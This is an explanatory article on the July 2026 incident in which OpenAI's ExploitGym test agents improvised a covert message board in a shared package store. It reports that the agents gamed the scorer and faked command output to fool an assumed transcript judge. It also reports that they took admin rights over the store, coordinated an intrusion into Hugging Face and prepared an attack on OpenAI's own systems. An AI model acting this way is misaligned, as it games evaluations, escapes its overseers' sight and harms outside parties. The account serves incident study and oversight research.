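# Unauthorised coordination among AI agents and the capability of the group

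## Agents, isolation and the July 2026 tests

Unauthorised coordination among AI agents is communication or joint work that their developers did not provide for or permit. The best documented case took place in July 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, during a routine test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how those agents worked together. It comes from researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study risks from AI.

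An agent here is one run of an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. The model is a large file of numbers that stays fixed once training ends. A developer can load the same file onto many machines and start as many runs as the hardware allows. Each run has access only to its own task, the output of its own tools and the text it has written so far, so a thousand agents can run the same model without sharing any memory. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the benchmark that OpenAI later used in July, and found that an average task took 70 minutes and about 375 calls to the model. Many of the July agents ran for days.

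The transcript of a run records the agent's actions, their results and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). When investigators write that an agent believed or wanted something, they are mostly relying on that text.

Developers usually test agents in isolation. Each agent works in its own sandbox, a walled-off computing environment that should give it no way to reach other agents or the open internet. This is partly for safety. OpenAI switches off its protective filters when it tests hacking skill, to see the most a model can do, and an agent without those filters could do real damage outside the sandbox. Isolation also keeps scores accurate, because a score should reflect one agent's work on one problem, not an answer the agent looked up or got from another agent.

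Complete isolation is awkward because agents need to install software. Wang and colleagues put each agent in a container with four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and sent its traffic through a proxy that blocked everything except a short list of software sources. OpenAI's containers fetched their packages from an internal store running Artifactory. All the agents in the July tests used the same store, where they came across one another.

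### What counts as unauthorised coordination

Developers routinely let their agents communicate with each other. OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams, in which a model can start a small number of subagents, assign them parts of a job and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool that the company supplies. In the July 2026 tests, the agents had separate tasks and no such tool, and they built a channel out of something meant for another purpose. OpenAI wrote that its models had "communicated through unauthorized channels". It thinks the habit of improvising channels grew out of training with the official tool.

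Copies of one model also behave alike without exchanging anything. If a thousand of them are given similar problems, many will find the same trick, which can look like a plan from outside. Wijk and colleagues found a small example on the July message board, where the agents left notes and files for one another. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent, responding to clutter on the board, made its own mailbox and reasoned that it was introducing a new convention. The investigators think it came up with the idea independently. Some eight hours after that, a third agent opened another agent's mailbox, noted the format and copied it. Only this last step shows the idea passing between agents. The agents were all using the board by then, so they were in contact, but similar behaviour alone would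 not have shown this. The investigators relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

A person who sets forty agents on a company's network and tells each what to attack has coordinated them and bears the responsibility. The evidence that Wijk and colleagues saw suggests that no person coordinated the agents this way in July. People had given all or nearly all of them an ordinary test task, with an explicit rule against solving it by other means. Some agents later gave orders to others, and some recipients may have taken these for legitimate instructions.

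Collusion is unauthorised coordination meant to gain an advantage the developers did not intend. Most of the ideas the July agents shared fit this definition because they were about ways to cheat. A smaller part fits less well, because some agents worked together to find the intended solution.

### ExploitGym, the flag and the scorer

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is hard even for specialists, and ExploitGym measures whether an AI agent can do it. The benchmark has 898 tasks, all drawn from real flaws that maintainers have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

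For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. This input often only crashes the program. By default, the agent does not receive the fix, which would reveal the cause of the flaw. The program under attack, the target, runs in a separate container. The agent can send the target any number of inputs and request a reset to a clean state.

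The flag is a piece of secret data in the target's environment that the agent must submit to prove it succeeded. No legitimate use of the program reveals it. In the tasks on ordinary programs, for instance, a small helper tool with administrator rights can read the flag, but the agent can start that tool only by forcing the target to run code the agent chose. A correct flag should therefore mean that the agent broke in.

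A captured flag does not show how the agent obtained it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags within the two-hour limit, but 90 of them through a flaw other than the one specified in the task. The benchmark's designers therefore added a second check, in which another AI agent reads the transcript and judges whether the attack used the specified flaw. They compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts; one agreed with the experts every time and the other in 56 cases. In the published design, the scorer, which is the automatic process that decides whether an agent has passed, therefore checks both the flag and the judge's verdict. By that standard, the best model in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, passed 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 120.

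As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran the benchmark without the judge. The July agents did not know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that something would inspect their transcripts. Within hours they had worked out the formula that generated the flags. Submitting the result would have earned a pass, but they spent days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine to a judge.

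Many of the tasks gave agents little chance of passing honestly. Wang and colleagues concede that some of the flaws in their tasks may not be exploitable, and they do not have a known solution for every task. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, whereas OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model has solved in its internal tests. These figures seem inconsistent, because impossible tasks are also unsolved and so should make up the smaller share. OpenAI had no judge, so it may have counted tasks as solved when agents obtained the flag by another route. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

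### The July incident in brief

OpenAI resumed its ExploitGym tests on 7 July 2026, after a pause to deal with an earlier security problem, and launched tens of thousands of agents. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised from folder names in the package store. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Around 95% of these agents ran an unreleased OpenAI research model, which METR and Redwood call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI found evidence of its involvement on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

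### The two investigations

METR and Redwood first agreed to a two-day visit but ended up spending six days at OpenAI over three visits between the end of July and mid-August, largely because the early data were sparse. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and found 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack. They could trace only three of those 15 to a writer in the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected for them. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a plain text search for the board's address, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and probably the responsible agent for six more. Wijk and colleagues estimated their coverage of the agents' activity on the board at slightly over 90%. They also had a copy of the board, whose 1.2 million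 entries made up roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

The data are good for the period they cover, 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The data leave out the message boards that agents had improvised during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators also could not run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had shut down.

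OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. It allowed thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim chain-of-thought excerpts in the private version, and some of the others are paraphrased. The investigators say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but their access depended on OpenAI's consent throughout.

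The analysis is open to more serious doubt. The three investigators had six days and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). They could not read them all, so they handed most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was deliberately deceiving them, but could not rule it out.

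Some findings depend on Sol much more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts that the text search returned, and the messages were sorted into basic types using fixed text patterns. But the figure of 700 attackers comes from Sol's classification of the transcripts, as do many of the judgements about what agents were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol's summaries may have made the agents' joint work look more impressive than it was.

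OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, with key findings that the security firm CrowdStrike had helped to validate. The report covers more of the events, from the first notes between agents in May to the clean-up in late July, and draws on training data that the outside investigators did not have, but it gives less evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared its 37 pages with the 91 from METR and Redwood and noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents, any computer code and the messages its staff had shown at a conference weeks earlier. The company is still reviewing separately how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing.

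The two reports are only partly independent. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own, while Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's text before publication or set out to confirm it. The reports also differ on some details. Both describe an agent that found Hugging Face login credentials on the internet on 10 July and posted them to the board, but Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14.

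## How isolated agents found a way to communicate

In May, before the July message board, agents at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in the company's package store. OpenAI erased those notes in early July, and within about two days new agents had started leaving notes again.

A package store keeps copies of software that people would otherwise download from the internet. When an agent requests a package, the store sends its copy, downloading one first if necessary. OpenAI had given its agents a single shared login for getting packages, and the login also let them write files. The agents used these ordinary permissions to build the first board, and OpenAI found that they did not need to exploit any flaw.

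### Notes in the store, May to July

The earliest known file that an agent wrote to the store dates from 20 April 2026, but OpenAI's account of the board starts on 8 May. During a training run that day, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make the store fetch the documents. The attempt failed, but it happened to leave a file behind.

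On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" This is the first known message. OpenAI does not say that the agent had seen the stray file from four days earlier, so it may well have had the idea independently.

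The next day, other agents probing the store found notes of this kind, and over time more of them added their own requests. Two OpenAI employees said at Black Hat, a security conference, in August that agents also answered notes on the early board and that the exchange gradually spread across separate experiments, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's chronology also includes a second copy of the store, where the first confirmed two-way exchange took place on 17 June.

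Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from this period, dated 26 June, from an agent working on ExploitGym. The agent found the notes and remarked that agents with different tasks had made themselves a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. OpenAI's account is the only source for the rest of the events before July.

Heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down late on 4 July. OpenAI's engineers found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline and started a new one in the early hours of 6 July, which erased the messages. They also withdrew the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given agents control. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem.

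It had fixed the break-in. An alert in June had already led staff to the board, but incident response leaders did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating. The new store still let agents create entries that other agents could see. Wijk and colleagues note that this required only the minimal permissions needed to install software.

### Two new boards on 8 July

OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The first of the agents that would later use the main board began work at around 21:00 (all times are UTC). The agents had no memory of earlier runs, and the store held no old messages. Even so, by 17:00 the next day some agents were communicating through the store again, using a different feature from the one that later became popular.

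An agent that knew nothing of this started the main board. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. At about 16:00 on 8 July, it discovered that it could create folders in the store. It was hoping to find useful code or leaked information there, and it made several test folders to see how it could use them. Over the next seven hours, it concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output of the faulty step, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. By then it had also noticed that many other agents were using the same store. It reasoned that they "may solve same or related tasks" and that it could reach them through folder names. At about 23:00, it created a folder and used the name to ask for help and an idea.

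OpenAI gives an earlier time, 16:01, for the first message after the rebuild. That is roughly when PHASEONE10841 made its first test folders, so OpenAI may have counted a test as a message. Wijk and colleagues treat those folders as experiments with the store and say the agent first tried to contact anyone seven hours later.

### Traces, inference and imitation

Agents could notice one another in the store before any had written a message. The store did not separate its users' activity, so one agent could see what others had been fetching. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase the reasoning of an agent that spotted other users' requests and judged this important. An agent can infer from such traces that others are running at the same time, that some may have similar problems, and that they might read what it writes.

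OpenAI found a similar sequence when it reviewed its training runs. Agents wrote notes into a shared service for their own purposes, often as a memory aid or to test the service. Other agents came across the notes, and some inferred that they were not alone and could use the service to collaborate. OpenAI illustrates this with a made-up example, in which an agent puts its answer to question 12 into a web address on a shared index page and asks for the answer to question 19.

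The messages of 8 July were very short, and a human reader would struggle to understand most of them. PHASEONE10841's request named its task, described the flaw in two words, and gave no other background. Yet agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared much context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

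The messages were also easy to find. Their names all began with "zz", and the tool that agents normally used to list the folders sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so an agent looking through the store for something else would see the messages first. "Whoa! Shared Artifactory cache is a covert mailbox among agents", one agent reasoned. Another guessed that there might be hundreds of agents running in parallel, some with their own tasks, and decided to make use of them.

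Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages, so the second three hours added 23 agents, fewer than half as many as the first three. Agents already searching the store seem to have joined the board quickly, and its growth then seems to have slowed. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

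PHASEONE10841 wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that most of them had found its own message and copied the method. But agents did invent the idea more than once, in May and then at least twice on 8 July. Imitation is therefore a better explanation for the size of the main board than for the repeated appearance of new boards.

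These inventions may not be fully independent. Most of the July agents ran on a research model that was trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training made the model think of a message board more readily. Wijk and colleagues also found agents communicating in at least three other ways within the store, as well as through outside services, and mention reports that other companies' agents improvised boards. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages sent through the store in the period. When its staff finally shut the traffic down on 20 July, they disabled 311 separate sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

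### Impossible tasks and long runs

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board, and most of those that did were stuck. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213 different tasks, and at most about 15 of those were among the 700 that some model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

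An unsolved task may still be possible, and nobody has a list of the impossible ones. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible, in an email to the writer of a blog post, *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. Their estimate assumes that the target programs run without their usual security defences. The blogger did not know whether OpenAI had left the defences on. If it had, the impossible share was probably higher. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and repeated the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, the model succeeded on only 21.

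An impossible task could plausibly lead an agent to the board. Wijk and colleagues argue that such a task drives an agent to search widely for ways to cheat. Because the tasks concern flaws in existing software, the agent often thinks of downloading another version of the program or looking up instructions, which leads it to the package store. The agents in the May cases had no hacking task, but they were missing a document or a data file and followed much the same path. OpenAI says it tries to repair broken training tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure every problem can be solved as intended.

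An agent can also respond to an impossible task by giving up. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 70 minutes for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and found that the models in the July tests rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks. This persistence may be why impossible tasks mattered so much in July.

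They also had time to keep going. OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its public products allow, and found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the board. This is partly because the first agents started about 26 hours before the main board existed, so any that finished within a day could not have joined it. PHASEONE10841 took seven hours to get from its first folder to its first message. Under the two-hour limit that Wang and colleagues used, it would have stopped before it asked anyone for help.

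This makes the 93% figure harder to interpret. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops. After a day or two, the agents still running will mostly be those with tasks they cannot solve, so a board that draws its members from them will be full of such tasks even if being stuck has no effect on an agent's willingness to join. Difficulty may have both changed what agents tried and kept them running longer, and these two effects cannot be separated using the percentage alone.

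The link with reasoning effort is somewhat better evidence of a cause, because OpenAI, not the agents, set the limits. This holds only if hard and easy tasks received the same mix of limits, and OpenAI does not say whether they did. It is also unclear why the extra effort mattered. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find the board by chance, but also more time to run out of legitimate approaches.

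The transcripts help because they show the order of events within a run. PHASEONE10841 found that its task was impossible and then asked for help. The agent with the missing protein file did much the same in May. But these agents became known because they wrote messages. Wijk and colleagues analysed transcripts almost entirely from agents that had used the board, so they could not compare those agents with others that were equally stuck but did not use it.

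Many agents must have had a hopeless task. If OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents numbered only 20,000, and it spread the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. That is more than three times the number of agents that used the main board. So having a hopeless task was not enough to lead an agent to the board, and most agents that had one probably never reached it.

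An experiment could separate these causes by giving copies of one model solvable and impossible tasks with the same limits, with and without a shared store. Nobody has published such a test of the July research model. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on ExploitGym in which it replaced the bare instructions it uses for testing research models with the instructions and software of Codex, its commercial coding product. The tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI measured attacks rather than messages between agents, so the result may not carry over to the board. But it suggests that the way a developer sets up its agents strongly affects what they do when they face an impossible task.

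## What the agents exchanged and how they divided the work

Between 7 and 13 July, agents created about 1.1 million entries on the main board, and 87% of them were pieces of files. Each entry was a folder name with a limited number of characters, so to send a program or a set of notes, an agent compressed it, encoded it as plain text, cut the text into pieces and created an entry for each piece. Another agent could collect the pieces, put them in order and reverse the steps, and many agents had scripts for this. Wijk and colleagues traced the pieces to 5,161 files, an average of about 190 pieces each.

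They sorted the messages into five types, mainly by their opening words:

| Type of message | Number, 7–13 July | Typical opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | answer, reply, info, idea, urgent |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | ask, help, request, find |
| Results | 6,716 | result, report, share, test |
| Coordination | 3,810 | assign, claim, hold, veto, go |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | varied from script to script |

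These add up to about 70,300 messages, or nearly 60 per agent. The investigators also use a figure of 63,000, which matches the total for the first three types alone. Another 75,000 entries fitted no type, and most of those are probably pieces of files that the search patterns missed.

Sorting messages by their opening words is crude, because a reply counts as information even if it contains only thanks or an order. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, one agent assigned others to map the routes out of the company's network, but its message was counted as information because it began with the code for a reply. The count of coordination messages is therefore probably too low, and many of the 37,386 messages in the largest group may have carried little information.

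Questions were especially common on the first evening, and some led to long exchanges. One agent asked another to share a working attack on an image-processing program. The second replied that its attack used a different flaw, but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent the exact version of the program. Other requests took much longer to answer. At about 08:00 on 9 July, the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, asked whether anyone had login details to get a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. More than 25 hours later, an agent that had taken up the search found some and posted them.

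The files let agents pass on finished work. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files posted up to 19 July and could decode 4,489. The other 23% were incomplete or corrupted. Most of the decoded files were compressed archives, about 400 were programs in Python or JavaScript, and 28 were in a format that the encryption tool OpenSSL produces. The investigators opened or ran only a small number, so the contents of most files are unknown. From 9 July, agents also stored files in an outside account whose login details they had found online.

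A few posts seem to have had most of the influence. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how much each message changed what its readers did. The top-rated post, from about 17:00 on 9 July, was a bundle of code for planting modified programs in the package store.

### Names, replies and mailboxes

Agents chose their own names, usually after their tasks. The name PHASEONE10841, for example, combined the name of the program the agent had to attack with the number of the flaw. Agents with the same task often added a letter, as in 23619B and 23619E. The investigators at first doubted that each name belonged to a single agent, but once they could trace messages to transcripts, they found that it usually did.

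One typical message opens with "zzR_JANFE78_TO_FEBFE78B_OS2308", which gives the type of message (a reply), the sender, the recipient and apparently the time, 23:08. The sender then praises the recipient's finding, offers help and ends with a label for the recipient to use in answering. An agent could presumably search the list for such labels instead of reading everything. Wijk and colleagues counted 24,778 addressed messages, using a strict rule that probably missed many others.

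By the evening of 9 July, 22 hours after the first message, the list of entries had reached 14 megabytes, about as much text as twenty novels. Because of the list's size, an agent called AIC71C made the first mailbox. It asked only one other agent to leave a result there, "if convenient", and nobody used the mailbox.

Some five hours later, 23619E had the same idea and posted a public note asking others to put their replies inside its folder. Minutes after that, it tried to leave a message in 23619B's mailbox, found that 23619B had none, and went back to the main list. Five hours later, 23619B, which seems to have had the same task, wrote to 23619E's mailbox. By 11 July that mailbox held 12 entries, and 23619B had made a mailbox of its own.

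The first agent known to have copied the mailbox idea got it from an agent called H3BLOSC, whose mailbox was then seven minutes old. The copying agent reasoned that its own folder would be shorter to read than the main list, and its mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted 19,504 messages in mailboxes.

Two agents invented the mailbox separately because the list was growing. Inventing it was probably easy, since these models had learned from human text full of inboxes and folders. But a mailbox is useful only if other agents write to it, and getting them to do so took hours, even between two agents already in contact.

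*The Hermon Moment* (2026) calls such conventions the board's first clearly social products, and cites research in which language-model agents arrived at shared conventions that nobody had imposed. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) argues that the board was a social network, with chosen identities, norms and a form of governance. It compares the agents to people in a disaster, who gather on whatever channel still works and improvise rules. The comparison fits how the board began, but people in a crowd lack the shared context that seems to have helped these agents understand one another's terse messages and may also have helped with new conventions.

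### Owners, holds and signatures

The agents shared a list of messages, planted programs, stolen accounts and a hacked computing environment. Two agents that changed the same thing at once could ruin each other's work. They dealt with this partly by naming an owner for a shared resource. An agent could also post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to let them proceed, or VETO to block a plan.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one case that Wijk and colleagues describe, a team had built a substitute for one of the programs under attack and stored it where they hoped the test system would load it. Agent B owned the stored copy, and under the team's rule only B could write to it. The copy disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D tested its own copy but hesitated to upload it because this would break the rule. D looked at how long a teammate had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown,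 and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and held off writing to the stored copy.

A request to hold could also stop a larger group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how JAN183411, an agent that had gained control of Hugging Face servers, asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data out. Other agents reasoned that they should respect the request and wait for a GO. In the early hours of 13 July, agents had prepared an attack on OpenAI's own package store but waited for a signal from other agents before releasing it.

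The package store did not enforce any of these rules. One agent noticed that many others were breaking a hold but decided to keep to it. Another found login details for a cloud service and, seeing no hold on them, concluded that it was free to check what they gave access to. Any agent could also post a GO, so others could treat one as having more authority than it did. OpenAI found an agent that had paused because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

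This made it important to know who had posted an order, but the name on it was not proof because any agent could use any name. At around 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. A different agent raised the possibility of deliberate impersonation. CDA23, which was coordinating much of the work that day, responded with digital signatures.

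A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. CDA23 kept one key secret and posted the other, the public key, on the board at 07:33. It used the secret key to compute a signature from the text of each message and added the signature at the end. With the public key, any agent could check that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody had altered it. The method could not show who that holder was, only that later messages came from whoever had posted the public key.

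Signatures spread much faster than mailboxes. Within two hours and twenty minutes, 19 agents had posted public keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, 90 of them from CDA23. At least some agents checked the signatures properly, but another considered whether to verify a signed message, ran the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

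### The handover and the coordinators

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent found the board and saw that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841. It took the name PHASEONE[big] (the bracketed part replaces text that OpenAI withheld). It told the founder that it had a much larger budget left, enough to do far more work before its run ended, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, so it posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects.

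The notes saved some work at once. PHASEONE[big] decided to skip one piece of source code after reading that another agent had already inspected it. But the founder also passed on its biggest mistake, telling PHASEONE[big] that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that it would check how an agent had obtained the flag. OpenAI was running no such check, but much of the work that PHASEONE[big] then organised was meant to defeat one.

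PHASEONE[big] soon began to delegate. At 09:41 on 9 July, it told another agent which parts of the surrounding virtual machine it was examining, and suggested that the other agent take different parts to avoid duplication. By 13:00 it had made 31 assignments, 9 of them on ways to falsify the record of an agent's actions. It eventually sent hundreds. It often assigned a long-running agent to recruit agents near the end of their budgets for risky experiments.

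Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as its activity declined and other coordinators became busier. These percentages are uncertain because they compare counts from two different methods.

PHASEONE[big]'s influence extended beyond its own messages because agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. Even 17% would be about 200 of the 1,200 agents.

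When the Hugging Face attack became promising on 11 July, an agent called MARB051 posted an alert and set up a place on the board for the work. JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, then assigned agents to separate "lanes". Some looked for weaknesses, some looked for login details, and others mainly handled communication. PHASEONE[big] was not a main coordinator of the attack and was never in charge of the whole board.

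*The Hermon Moment* describes this order as both horizontal and vertical, and the horizontal part seems to have been larger in the attack. Sol examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, but they also saw many agents take on a part of the work without much deliberation, so a coordinator did not have to recruit each one.

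The coordinators could stop running at any time. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped together, probably because an outside process ended their runs. By then, all eleven agents that Sol had classified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped or were stopping. Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards, but many ordinary agents had stopped too, so the drop does not show how much the coordinators mattered. The next day, agents still organised new work under CDA23.

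### Where coordination failed

Nobody has measured how often these arrangements worked. Wijk and colleagues had Sol search every transcript for joint projects and team structures, but they did not have time to read much of its analysis. The evidence for both successes and failures is therefore mostly individual cases, many of which Sol selected.

Duplicated work was a problem from early on. When PHASEONE[big] took up its role, it reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts", and it often asked agents to avoid them when assigning work, but the duplication continued. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify the output of their commands before another agent announced the version that spread. The investigators suggest that the earlier methods may not have spread because the agents that found them had not posted ready-to-use code with instructions. Agents could easily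 miss a discovery among so many entries. They also never settled on a single way to split and number the pieces of a file.

Some agents ignored requests to pause. OpenAI quotes a complaint about OURC817C, whose programs on Hugging Face's servers kept writing output to a shared location every one to three minutes. These writes blocked another group's queue, and OURC817C's side had not paused when asked. The programs ran automatically, so to comply, an agent would have had to read the request and then change or stop each program.

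In another case, an agent had posted a hold on a shared code repository. When it was about to run a job from the repository, it found that somebody had changed the contents, so the job would run the wrong code. The agent suspected that someone "reckless or malign" was responsible, and decided to restore the right version as soon as possible and post a veto. The investigators do not say whether the other agent had seen the hold.

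Vetoes failed when agents left too little time for them. One agent posted a plan with higher stakes than usual and said it would go ahead unless a particular agent objected. It waited only about 40 seconds, got no answer, and proceeded. In the earlier ExploitGym tests by Wang and colleagues, the GPT-5.5 agent called the model about every 11 seconds on average. At that pace, the other agent would have taken only three or four steps before the deadline, and it would have seen the plan only if it happened to check the board in one of those steps. The first agent could therefore infer almost nothing from the silence about whether the other agreed.

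Vetoes worked when an agent waited for an answer. One agent wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset through a hacked account and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent objected, and the first dropped the plan.

False alarms wasted attention too. Some agents set up scripts, called trip-wires, to notify the board when the scorer read their flag. Several of them then opened their own flag file by accident, set off the alert and apologised. The investigators also had trouble telling real alerts from false ones. Their search found 351 trip-wire messages, and they expect that most did not come from the scorer.

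Wrong predictions could change other agents' plans. The agents' containers occasionally crashed and reset to an earlier state, and agents wanted to know when this would happen next. On the evening of 9 July, an agent called OUR057A announced that the resets were periodic, predicted another at 20:20, and told a team to prepare for it. Other agents quickly pointed out that the prediction was wrong. PHASEONE[big] later assigned the problem to one agent, which made little progress, and the agents did not expect the two large waves of resets that came around midnight on 10 July.

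Another agent then assumed that the gap between those two waves would repeat. It warned others of a third wave and persuaded some to speed up their experiments, but no wave came at the predicted time. Agents also began to collect better data. The first to try automatic monitoring produced only accidental entries and an apology. A second agent, NEWSIG, took over and built a script that posted to the board at regular intervals, so that a break in the posts would show when its container had reset. The posts stopped early on 12 July. The investigators' impression is that this gave the other agents the exact time of a reset and one minor detail of how resets worked.

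## Why agents joined in and helped one another

Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon most of the agents on the message board had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00, and tag the reasons those agents gave.

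| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of earlier attempts, from private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
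| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The categories overlap, and the average agent received between three and four tags. Sol also chose a main reason for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the tags closely. They warn that these two reasons are hard to tell apart, since an old transcript might contain a solution and also show how the scorer worked. The last row counts only agents that wrote about helping, and others may have been just as willing to help.

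OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra recalls expecting the same before the investigation and being wrong. The agents could already compute their flags and mainly wanted to make them look honestly earned. For an agent that still thought its task was possible, a genuine solution would also have achieved this, so the 89 is less odd than it looks.

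Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. JAN183411, one of its coordinators, reasoned that private logs might include earlier attempts at its own task. It also reasoned that even failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had enough budget left to "help broader ecosystem". That reasoning alone would fit at least three of the tags.

### A shared obstacle, and help without gain

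The agents had different tasks but, as they understood it, the same kind of scorer. An attack on a video tool doesn't help an agent that has to break into a browser, but a trick that fools the scorer would help agents on both tasks. An agent loses almost nothing by sharing the trick, because one agent's pass does not lower another's score. So even agents that cared only about their own tasks could gain from sharing what they knew about the scorer.

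But an agent that cared only about its own task would do better still by reading everything and contributing nothing. Wijk and colleagues considered a version of this free-riding, in which an agent works on its own task while encouraging others to do the generally useful work. They did not notice any, although agents did prefer work that would also help their own task, and a small fraction did only such work. They list twelve searches that they ran over the full set of transcripts. One looked for agents that helped others without a clear benefit, but none looked for free-riding, so they could have missed it.

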